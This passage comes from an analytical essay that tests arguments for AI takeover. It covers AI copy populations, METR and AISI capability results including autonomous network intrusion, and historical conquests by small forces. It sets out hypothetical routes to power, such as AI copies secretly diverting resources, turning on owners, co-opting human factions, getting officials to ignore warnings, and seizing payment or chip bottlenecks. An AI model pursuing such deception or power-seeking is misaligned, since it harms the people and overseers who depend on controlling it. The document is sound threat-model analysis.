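A headcount understates what AI copies could do in some ways. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people. They could also be cheap. Denain and colleagues estimate that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 when an engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. A developer can also pass on whatever one copy learns to all the others, while every new engineer has to spend years learning the trade.

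An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what a small team of copies can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings on a common forum. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap that defined the task, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. But the agents spent over 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, and the task had a score that showed whether an idea had worked.

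Without such a score, copies can all make the same mistake. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in five, all three miss it less than one time in a hundred. Identical copies that read the document in the same way may all miss it one time in five, whether there are three of them or a million. Giving the copies different instructions or information would help, but it wouldn't remove a blind spot from their shared training.

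Another limit comes from the parts of a job that more workers can't speed up. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes it. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI copies can do 90 per cent of the work on a project. If they do that part a hundred times faster, the project finishes in about a ninth of the time. If they do it a million times faster, the project still takes a tenth of the time, because the remaining work goes no faster than before. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

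A hostile AI could skip human review, but it would still have to wait for physical experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. AI research takes place on computers, but its experiments use chips that could otherwise run more copies of the AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of chips for experiments shouldn't run any AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people.

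The same limit makes a large population of AIs hard to hide. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts. If each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky estimates, a secret headquarters running a million copies on similar chips would use as much electricity as roughly 360,000 American homes.

### Does an AI need a civilisation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this discussion starts from the wrong assumption. They address the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the idea that taking over the world requires a civilisation makes sense for humans, but one AI could be dramatically more capable than any person.

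They add that AIs would quickly become numerous anyway. Once computers can do something at all, they can usually do it on a huge scale soon after, as happened with arithmetic and speech recognition. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. If an AI became clever enough to win with a million instances, a million would probably be running before long.

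An AI could also use people's computers, factories and DNA-synthesis laboratories until it had built replacements, so it would not have to build an economy first. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans started with nothing on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, so a superintelligence that started with modern industry should find it much easier.

They are probably right that an AI wouldn't need its own industry before it became dangerous. Their comparison with early humans is weaker, because people took thousands of generations to get from the savannah to a factory, and it isn't obvious how much of that time better thinking would have saved. Their argument also depends on a superintelligence, while Karnofsky tries to make his without one.

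Grace doubts that intelligence brings this kind of advantage, pointing out that elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. She thinks human power comes from large, cooperating societies. That view is less of a problem for Karnofsky's argument than for Yudkowsky and Soares's, because hundreds of millions of AI copies would be as large as a society. Grace even guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating.

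Her more damaging objection to the population argument is that a growing AI workforce could enrich people without giving the AI any power. AI systems don't usually draw wages. A company that runs a million copies keeps the money they earn, and its customers keep what the copies make. Karnofsky's argument works only if the copies secretly divert money and computing power, or turn on their owners after years of apparently loyal service.

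Grace also asks how much of AI's total thinking would go towards taking power. If OpenAI's hardware supported 25 million digital workers and one in a thousand secretly pursued its own ends, the conspiracy would have 25,000 members. That is the size of a large intelligence agency, which could do great harm but is far smaller than a rival civilisation.

Finally, people would have AI tools of their own. Someone with a calculator does almost as well on a big financial decision as someone who can multiply instantly in their head, because fetching the calculator takes little of the total time. Grace therefore expects AI agents to have only a small lead over well-equipped people on large, slow tasks such as advanced science. But she expects a substantial lead in fast-changing strategic situations, which would be common in a war.

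### How current systems measure up

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR's staff give the model many tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

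In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that it is so wide because models could already do nearly all of the test tasks. For the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

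*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results from a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

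AI agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tests. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between results from real work and forecasts based on benchmarks is widening. Part of the gap may arise because researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, but a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week.

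Humans and AIs are more evenly matched in cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how, by December, two models had solved a much harder range with stronger security, where the builders left no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

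The models had to recover the main administrator's scrambled password for the fictional company's research network. AISI gave them only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

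That price matters more for the population argument than the time does. For a million dollars, an attacker could pay for nearly 6,000 such attempts and aim each at a different organisation. Human experts of this quality are scarce, so few attackers could ever have hired thousands at once. Companies already run agents in large numbers, and Anthropic has reported about 30,000 running at once on one of its internal platforms. That is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but it would still be a very large team of hackers.

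The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do. Better tools or a human guide might improve it. But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse, and one important Windows protection was off too. A mistake in the simulated network's setup let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Above all, the network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the network, that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable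 security team. He added that the network may still be more secure than many real ones.

METR's tasks also lack opponents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its early tasks and real ones. None of the early tasks involved coordinating or competing with other agents, and METR thought both would make tasks harder. A model that fails half its attempts can still have a long time horizon, because it can try again on an unchanged task. But a government that discovers a failed attack may disconnect the network, arrest the people who helped and warn its allies.

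Defenders would also learn from repeated attempts by thousands of copies. If a security team catches one copy, it can look for the same technique everywhere else, and copies with the same training may tend to choose the same techniques. But the attackers could share the lessons of each failure within seconds, while a hospital or water company can take weeks to install a fix. Neither METR's tasks nor AISI's ranges measure which side would learn faster.

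## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show?

In a war of conquest, unlike in these tests, the people under attack fight back, change their tactics and look for allies. Kokotajlo's conquistador essay rests on three such wars. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Three small groups of Europeans quickly won control of societies or trade routes far larger than themselves.
2. They won through somewhat better technology, and through strategy and diplomacy that brought them local allies.
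3. An AI could have advantages of about the same size over people.
4. An AI could therefore take over a large part of the world without godlike technology, perhaps by advising one human faction against another.

He claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible" and doesn't estimate how often they succeed. He also warns that he isn't a historian and worked from Wikipedia. Historians accept much of his outline but disagree with him, and with one another, about why the Europeans won.

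### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Diego Velázquez, the Spanish governor of Cuba, had put him in charge of the expedition and then changed his mind, so Cortés was acting against orders. The Aztec empire, which lay inland, had several million people. Its rulers, the Mexica, lived in Tenochtitlan, an island city of over 200,000.

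*The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* describes how Cortés got an interpreter. After he defeated the Tabascans, a people on the coast, they gave him gold and twenty enslaved girls. One of them, Malintzin, spoke Mayan and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. A Spaniard who had learned Mayan after a shipwreck translated her Mayan into Spanish. This let Cortés negotiate with the Mexica empire's subjects and enemies. Malintzin also gathered intelligence for him and warned him of an attack the people of Cholula were planning.

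Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo recounts how its forces fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before its leaders chose an alliance. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and of local ways of fighting, and food and shelter. Their rulers also offered their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance, according to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*.

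The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. Cortés soon took him hostage and tried to rule through him. In the spring of 1520 a second Spanish force landed, about twice the size of the first, with orders from Velázquez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the new force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom he had left in the capital with a small garrison, massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned and was trapped there too. Moctezuma died in Spanish custody, and around the start of July the Spaniards fled the city by night with heavy losses.

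Cortés had lost his hostage and much of his army, but his allies in Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed Cuitlahuac, Moctezuma's brother and successor. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo gives estimates of 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats for the Aztecs. The city fell in August, a little over two years after Cortés landed.

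### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but it was in crisis. An epidemic, probably smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements further north, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac in about 1526 and then his chosen heir. Two of Huayna Capac's other sons fought a civil war over the succession. Daniel Rey writes in the *Spectator* that the empire also faced possible uprisings by the peoples it ruled.

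Atahualpa, one of the two brothers, had just won when Pizarro arrived. He had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby and agreed to a meeting because Pizarro promised peace, gifts and useful information. At the meeting the Spaniards killed his attendants and took him hostage. His army drew back, perhaps because the soldiers feared the strange weapons or feared for his life. Pizarro gave orders through him for some months and then murdered him. About a year after the ambush, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of several Inca generals.

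Securing the empire took far longer. The Spaniards ruled through puppets, chiefly Manco Inca, until he escaped and raised a revolt in 1536. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. As his followers lost heart, he withdrew to Vilcabamba, in forested mountains that were hard to attack. He and his successors kept an independent Inca state there until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival. The Spaniards spent part of that time fighting a civil war among themselves.

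Seizing the ruler worked better in Peru than in Mexico. Atahualpa's generals held back while he was a captive, but the Mexica eventually chose another ruler and attacked. An AI would have trouble using the same method against humanity today, since no one person gives orders to the whole world. It might still paralyse a single dictatorship or company by seizing its leader.

### Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

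In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, which linked the richest regions of the world. He usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. He found allies by exploiting local conflicts, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did.

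Kokotajlo reports that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. But according to the historian Roger Lee de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, failed to take Aden in 1513, and took Hormuz in 1515. Aden guards the mouth of the Red Sea, so the failure there left an important part of the plan undone.

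Albuquerque also had to defend Goa. In 1512 he returned from Malacca to find that soldiers of the Sultan of Bijapur held an important fort on the same island. His ships' guns did little damage to its walls, and the defenders fired back with cannons. He won on land, with pikemen and men carrying early firearms, who moved in drilled formations that Portuguese veterans had learned in Italy.

It is hard to tell how badly Afonso de Albuquerque was outnumbered at Malacca. The city's population and army were certainly much larger than his force, but the chroniclers exaggerated the numbers. For an earlier battle, the defence of Cochin in 1504, some of them wrote of 80,000 attackers against as few as a hundred Portuguese. De Jesus checked their figures and finds at most about 5,000 attackers, against roughly 130 Portuguese and the small army of Cochin. That lowers the ratio of attackers to Portuguese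 from 800 to 1 to less than 40 to 1, and counting the Portuguese side's local allies lowers it further.

### Who conquered whom?

Counting local allies makes an even bigger difference in Mexico. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the story that a few outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires astonishingly fast. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, his view is that native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. The table uses the figures in Kokotajlo's essay, taking "several million" Aztec subjects to mean five million.

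| Comparison | Odds |
|---|---|
| 500 Spaniards at the landing, against everyone in the empire | 10,000 to 1 against Cortés |
| 1,000 Spaniards at the siege, against the city's warriors | 80 to 1 up to 300 to 1 against Cortés |
| Cortés's whole army at the siege, against the city's warriors | Between 3.7 to 1 against Cortés and 2.5 to 1 in his favour |

The top row compares soldiers with a whole population, including children and people who hated the Aztecs. The bottom row compares two armies, which might have been about equal. Roughly one in 80 to one in 200 of the soldiers Cortés led were Spaniards.

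Kokotajlo could reply that this supports his argument, because Cortés arrived with no local allies and two years later had an enormous army, most of it native. In the model of recruitment used earlier, nearly all of Cortés's strength came from *r*, the share that an attacker recruits. But the war no longer looks like a victory by 500 men over millions. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight, and they might have said that they used a few hundred foreigners to destroy an old enemy.

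Carballo explains why Tlaxcala could expect to benefit from its alliance with Spain. A powerful city-state in the region usually taxed the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was building an empire that ruled its subjects directly. The two allies therefore had different ideas of what they were fighting for. Tlaxcala did benefit in some ways. The Spanish crown recognised it as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and its soldiers joined Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. But the Spaniards broke treaties with their native allies and became the rulers of the whole region.

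Alvarado repeated the pattern in Guatemala. He joined the Cakchiquel people against their enemies, the Quiché, then treated his allies so cruelly that the partnership collapsed. He spent several years putting down the resistance that followed.

All the written accounts come from people with something to gain. Conquistadors sent the Spanish crown reports of their services, and *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* argues that they deliberately understated how many native soldiers had fought. The Tlaxcalans, who were also asking the crown for privileges, produced a pictorial version in which they save Cortés's life during the siege. One Tlaxcalan history shows local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys where other sources record a battle, and a map by the Tlaxcalans' Otomi neighbours shows horsemen beheading people.

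Restall's critics think he overstates how many people still believe the old story. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, complains that he sometimes argues against comic-book stereotypes, but praises his research on the Africans, enslaved and free, who fought on the Spanish side. Even if the critics are right, the size of the native armies is a problem for any argument that counts only Europeans.

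Kokotajlo's idea of a war between humans and other humans advised by AI fits this history better than a war between humans and robots does. A faction could accept an AI's help without being stupid or wishing humanity harm, if it feared a rival more than it feared the AI. Like the Tlaxcalans, it might believe that it was the senior partner, perhaps correctly at first.

The harder step is from useful adviser to ruler. Kokotajlo asks why some clever local king didn't play the quarrelling Spaniards off against one another and win. He thinks Spanish cunning was part of the reason but that other causes mattered more, and he says little about them. One was surely that ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics kept killing the native population. An AI might also grow in numbers by copying itself. If it couldn't, its human allies might have a good chance of staying in charge.

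### The argument about disease

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, was the essay's most persistent critic. He argued in the comments that disease was the main cause of the conquests and that Kokotajlo had left it out. Europeans brought smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases to people who had no immunity to them, and by some estimates these eventually killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population. Barnett compared this with Africa, where many societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas, but their people had immunity to the same diseases. Europeans didn't conquer most of those societies until the late nineteenth century.

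Kokotajlo replied that disease had played no part in Albuquerque's victories, so it couldn't be necessary. He also argued that even a terrible epidemic would have left the conquerors greatly outnumbered. If a small force beat a society 10,000 times its size after disease had destroyed 90 per cent of that society's strength, it still beat the equivalent of a society 1,000 times its size.

Barnett answered that when most people in a society are dying, it loses more strength than the death toll alone would suggest, because commanders disappear, crops rot, and many survivors are blind, weak or busy nursing others. As another reader summarised the disagreement, Kokotajlo thought that a society which lost 90 per cent of its people would lose about 90 per cent of its power, while Barnett thought it might lose 99.9 per cent or more, mainly because it could no longer coordinate. On Barnett's figure,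 the 10,000-fold disparity shrinks to tenfold, which makes victory by a well-armed force much less surprising.

The dates of the epidemics give mixed evidence about how much the conquests depended on disease. In Mexico, Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala and captured the emperor before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, but he had also just been driven out of the city. He took it only after the disease had struck, so nobody can say whether he would have won without it. The first epidemic killed perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of the population, much less than the final toll. It also killed many of his native allies.

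Smallpox weakened both native armies, but this helps Kokotajlo's argument less than it may seem. Few Spaniards died of it, so their share of the power within their own alliance grew. Kokotajlo suggested in a comment that disease may have enabled them to betray their allies after the victory.

In Peru, the epidemic killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro invaded, and so helped cause the civil war that he exploited. Barnett's case is strongest here. Kokotajlo correctly replied that empires often have civil wars without epidemics, but Pizarro's 168 men would have had a much harder time if they had arrived ten years earlier.

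Kokotajlo also brought up the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europe's population, yet small bands of adventurers didn't take over its kingdoms. He admitted that he hadn't studied it. The comparison suggests that an epidemic alone isn't enough for such takeovers, but medieval Europe didn't face immune outsiders with better weapons.

As a compromise, Kokotajlo added the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He removed them after reading three long history books, which he said had confirmed his original view. One was an edition of *The Conquest of Mexico* and *The Conquest of Peru*, which William Prescott wrote in the 1840s, long before most of the modern research on native allies. Another was Charles Mann's *1493*. Kokotajlo thought Mann exaggerated the effect of smallpox on the siege, because Cortés still had to fight his way in against a huge and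 determined army.

The caveat should have stayed, at least for Peru. Keeping it weakens the argument only a little, because wars and crises are common and a patient attacker could wait for one. Barnett replied that if a crisis is the main reason a conquest succeeds, we should worry about whatever might cause the crisis. For AI, that could be an engineered pandemic, in which case the conquistadors' skill at diplomacy would be largely irrelevant.

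### Steel, horses and ships

Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, "but not that much better". Gunpowder was scarce, and a man in steel armour could still be killed. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than he did. He concludes that the Spaniards also had an advantage in strategic and diplomatic skill.

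Others think the weapons mattered more. According to BookPage's review of Camilla Townsend's *Fifth Sun*, a history of the Mexica based on their own writings, the Mexica were clever and effective but couldn't overcome Spanish horses, steel and guns. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay quoted a military historian who thinks any one of steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. Most of these were ancient technologies in Europe and Asia, so a Roman legion could have done much the same if it had been able to cross the Atlantic.

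Guns may have been the least important of the conquerors' advantages. De Jesus cites the historian John Guilmartin's judgement that the Spaniards could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder. Horses mattered more, and in Peru small groups of horsemen routed thousands of soldiers who had never faced a heavy cavalry charge. Infantry in Europe had needed centuries to learn how to stop one.

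The phrase "not that much better" is therefore misleading about the Americas. The Spaniards' equipment was ordinary by European standards but far better than their opponents'. The gap was still much smaller than the one between a modern army's equipment and nanotechnology. The Spanish flight from Tenochtitlan and Manco Inca's victories show that people with wood and stone weapons could beat soldiers with steel and horses when they chose the ground. Kokotajlo's conclusion that an attacker doesn't need godlike technology still holds, but these two cases can't show that a slight lead is enough.

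The evidence that the conquistadors were more cunning is thinner, and Kokotajlo calls the idea a "non-expert guess". He suggests that their cunning came from experience, because the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Pizarro's opponents in Peru had no such lessons to draw on. But Publishers Weekly reports that Restall finds the natives responded to the Spaniards shrewdly and pragmatically, and didn't take them for gods. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick attribute Cortés's survival to luck and to rivalries he could exploit. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo hopes, for the sake of the comparison, that intelligence could substitute for it.

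### Is holding ports the same as conquest?

Albuquerque's campaigns look like the best evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, since disease played no part and the enemy had gunpowder. Barnett objected that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports and hadn't conquered whole civilisations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state, and that winning while badly outnumbered is impressive regardless of what was captured.

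But the prize shows where the Portuguese advantage ended. Their ships could carry heavy guns and use them in formation, and few Asian states had a navy to match. Some merchant ships in the region didn't have iron nails. The Portuguese had no such lead on land. De Jesus describes a campaign of 1547 in which a later governor, João de Castro, landed near Broach in Gujarat with about 1,800 men and met the sultan's army of around 5,000. The Gujaratis retreated to draw the Portuguese away from their boats. Both commanders understood that the Portuguese were dangerous only near the water, so Castro ordered his men back to the river when he saw the trap, and the sultan declined to fight him there.

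The political scientist J. C. Sharman bases a general theory on this pattern. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong non-Western states. His book *Empires of the Weak* extends the argument to sea power. According to the publisher's summary at the London Review Bookshop, Europeans came to dominate the seas more or less by default, because rulers whose income came from land took little interest in maritime trade. Times Higher Education's article on the book adds that European trading rights in Asia largely depended on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal empire and China.

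De Jesus thinks it is too simple to say that rulers were indifferent, since many sultans welcomed merchants and several states fought hard for their trade. But he agrees with Sharman's description of Portuguese success as "capturing and defending coastal strong points in an environment of political fragmentation". He also sees little value in comparing the Portuguese in Asia with the Spaniards in America, because their circumstances were so different.

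Kokotajlo uses Albuquerque to answer the objection that disease explains the conquests, but the answer is incomplete because Albuquerque took a string of ports, not an empire. In the Americas, small forces helped bring down entire empires, but they were aided by epidemics and far better weapons. The Portuguese in Asia had neither advantage on land. None of Kokotajlo's three cases combines a complete conquest, healthy opponents and roughly equal technology.

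Asian states also caught up. China defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522 and copied the cannons it captured. Aceh, a sultanate on Sumatra, got modern weapons from the Ottomans and fought Portuguese Malacca for decades. In 1548 a Portuguese official wrote home that "the entire world is full of firearms". Two years earlier, another official had counted more than 130 smuggled cannons in the small kingdoms around Cochin, all bearing Portugal's royal coat of arms.

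Still, the Portuguese gained power over the people who lived in the ports and the merchants who had to sail past them. An AI might do something similar by controlling a bottleneck such as payments, satellites or chip production. The inland empires got most of their revenue from taxes on land, so they could tolerate the Portuguese. A modern country would find it much harder to ignore an AI that had taken over its payment system, so the same kind of foothold might give an AI much more power today.

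### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo thinks it unlikely that luck explains three such conquests by men from one corner of Europe within a few decades. He hadn't heard of Albuquerque when he began the essay, but guessed from the other two cases that there would be a third and went looking. Finding one is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquerors tends to miss the ones who failed. His claim that the conquistadors had few failures is wrong if it includes the wider world. Albuquerque failed at Aden, the Portuguese lost to China, and in 1541 Cortés joined a Spanish expedition against Algiers that ended in shipwreck and retreat.

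The attackers were also surprisingly disunited. Cortés fought the men who came to arrest him, Pizarro's followers fought one another, and rivals at court eventually had Albuquerque demoted. Kokotajlo infers from this that AIs might conquer the world even while competing fiercely among themselves. Whether they could depends on which side the losers join. The Spaniards whom Cortés defeated on the coast joined him, and nobody seems to have expected them to join the Mexica. But in Asia, Portuguese deserters sold their services to local rulers and helped spread the weapons that had given Portugal its lead. An AI that lost a struggle with other AIs might likewise turn to people for help and give them knowledge they lacked.

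Surprise helped most against people who had not heard of earlier attacks. Pizarro could repeat Cortés's trick of capturing the emperor because Atahualpa apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. If an AI openly attacked one country today, the others would at least have a warning, though they might disagree about what it meant, or see a chance to take revenge on the country under attack, as the Tlaxcalans did.

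The three cases show that comparing each side's total people, wealth and weapons is a poor way to predict the outcome when the larger side is divided, surprised or in crisis. The Aztec empire had enough warriors to destroy 500 Spaniards many times over, but many of the warriors within reach of its capital sided with the Spaniards. The cases don't show that a small force with a slight lead can usually beat a society 10,000 times its size.

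## Do other historical cases point the same way?

Kokotajlo's three conquerors came from the same part of Europe within a few decades, so their victories may have causes that don't apply elsewhere. Cases from other times and places are a better test of his conclusion. In Bengal, a small force again took over a rich state with local help. But the Mapuche of Chile and the Japanese kept their independence against better-armed powers. The United States also didn't conquer any country with the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had one. Humans' power over other apes is a looser comparison, but writers on AI often use it.

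### Bengal and the East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of English merchants. By the 1750s it had a small army and was competing with the French for trade in India, where the Mughal empire was collapsing. In 1756 Siraj-ud-Daulah, the Nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, India's richest province, captured the Company's stronghold in Calcutta. The Company retook the city early the next year.

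The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* describes how the Company then set out to replace the Nawab. It worked with Mahtab Rai, head of the Jagat Seth banking family, who feared that the Nawab would seize his fortune. The bankers and Robert Clive, the Company's commander, secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's generals.

The armies met near the village of Plassey on 23 June 1757. In *The Battle of Plassey*, his report to the Company a month later, Clive counted about 1,000 Europeans and 2,000 sepoys (Indian infantry) on his side against 50,000 men, or about 17 to 1. Rain put the Nawab's cannons out of action, while Clive's gunners kept their ammunition dry under tarpaulins. The Nawab's men assumed the British guns were useless too, and advanced into heavy fire.

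Clive had also noticed a large body of troops hovering on his right. They turned out to be his friends, but they gave no signal, so his men kept shooting to hold them off. After the battle they sent their congratulations. The Nawab's army lost about 500 dead, only one man in a hundred, and fled, while Clive lost 22.

Mir Jafar helped Clive by refusing to fight. In the earlier model, this reduced *f*, the share of resources that the defenders mobilised, without adding to the attacker's strength. Holding back is easier than changing sides, because a commander can still claim to be loyal if the attack fails. An AI might similarly persuade a general to delay an order, or an official to ignore a warning, without either feeling like a traitor.

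Mir Jafar got his throne but became little more than the Company's puppet. In 1765 the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which gave it money for more soldiers and further wars. According to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, the Company had 250,000 troops by the early nineteenth century, the vast majority of them Indian, and governed two thirds of the subcontinent by the mid-1850s. The Company could also win without a traitor's help, as it did at Buxar in 1764, when about 7,000 of its troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. The museum attributes that victory to better training and weapons.

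But a century after Plassey, the Company's rule still depended on Indian soldiers, who could endanger it by refusing to serve. In 1857, its Bengal Army had 24,000 Europeans and 135,000 Indians, according to the National Army Museum, and many of the Indians rebelled. Britain won the war that followed, but the Company lost India to the British Crown.

The Company had traded in Bengal for about a hundred years before Plassey, so it knew whom to approach. The political scientist Paul MacDonald explains conquest mainly through such connections in *Networks of Domination*, a book that McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6*. He asks why some European conquests of the nineteenth century were easy while others ended in disaster. Better weapons can't explain the difference if Europeans had them in both cases. He argues that conquest is easiest when the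 local elites have close ties to the conqueror but few to one another, because the conqueror can tell which collaborators to trust and the defenders can't organise. An AI that had spent years advising ministers and company directors would have similar ties, and might know more about each of them than they knew about one another.

Adria Lawrence, one of the book's reviewers, isn't convinced that the ties have to come first, because MacDonald's own chapters on South Africa and Nigeria suggest that conquerors can also form alliances during the conquest. She adds that aggression can ruin old friendships. Moroccan leaders had cooperated with France but came to distrust it as it moved troops into their territory and lent their sultan money on bad terms. An AI's first hostile act could likewise destroy much of the trust it had built up, if people found out who was responsible.

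### The Mapuche in Chile

The Mapuche of southern Chile faced the same Spanish horses and steel that had helped defeat the Incas. Pedro de Valdivia led the Spaniards into Chile in 1541, with thousands of auxiliaries from lands the Incas had ruled. They captured a Mapuche boy named Lautaro, who worked in Valdivia's stables as his servant. There he learned to handle horses and saw that they were ordinary animals. He escaped, became a war leader, and in 1553 led the forces that defeated and killed Valdivia.

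Learning from the enemy didn't bring immediate victory. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557. The next year, the Mapuche used a squad with firearms for the first time but lost, despite having at least 7,000 warriors against 200 Spaniards. By the end of the century they had a formidable cavalry. In December 1598, 600 warriors ambushed the Spanish governor and his force of 50 Spaniards and 300 auxiliaries, killing him and all but two of the Spaniards. Within six years, the Mapuche had destroyed seven Spanish cities, and Spain never regained control of the region south of the Bío Bío river. The Mapuche there stayed independent until Chile's army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

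Pizarro's tactic of seizing the emperor wouldn't have worked in Chile, because the Mapuche didn't have one. Local groups chose a shared commander, called a *toqui*, for a particular war, and could choose another if the Spaniards killed him. This partly conflicts with MacDonald's claim that division among the defenders helps the conqueror. Lawrence points out that a divided society may contain several groups each strong enough to keep fighting, while a united one can surrender all at once, as France did in 1940. The Mapuche were hard to conquer because they could cooperate without depending on one leader.

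Like the Mapuche, humanity has no single ruler to seize, but their case is less encouraging in other ways. Some Mapuche groups fought for Spain, and the defenders needed about fifty years to drive the Spaniards out. Southern Chile also had nothing as valuable as Peru's silver, so Spain had less reason to keep paying for the war.

### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry sailed four warships into the bay near Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open itself to foreign ships. Japan had restricted contact with foreigners for over two centuries and had no modern navy. Its government gave way, and by 1858 it had signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

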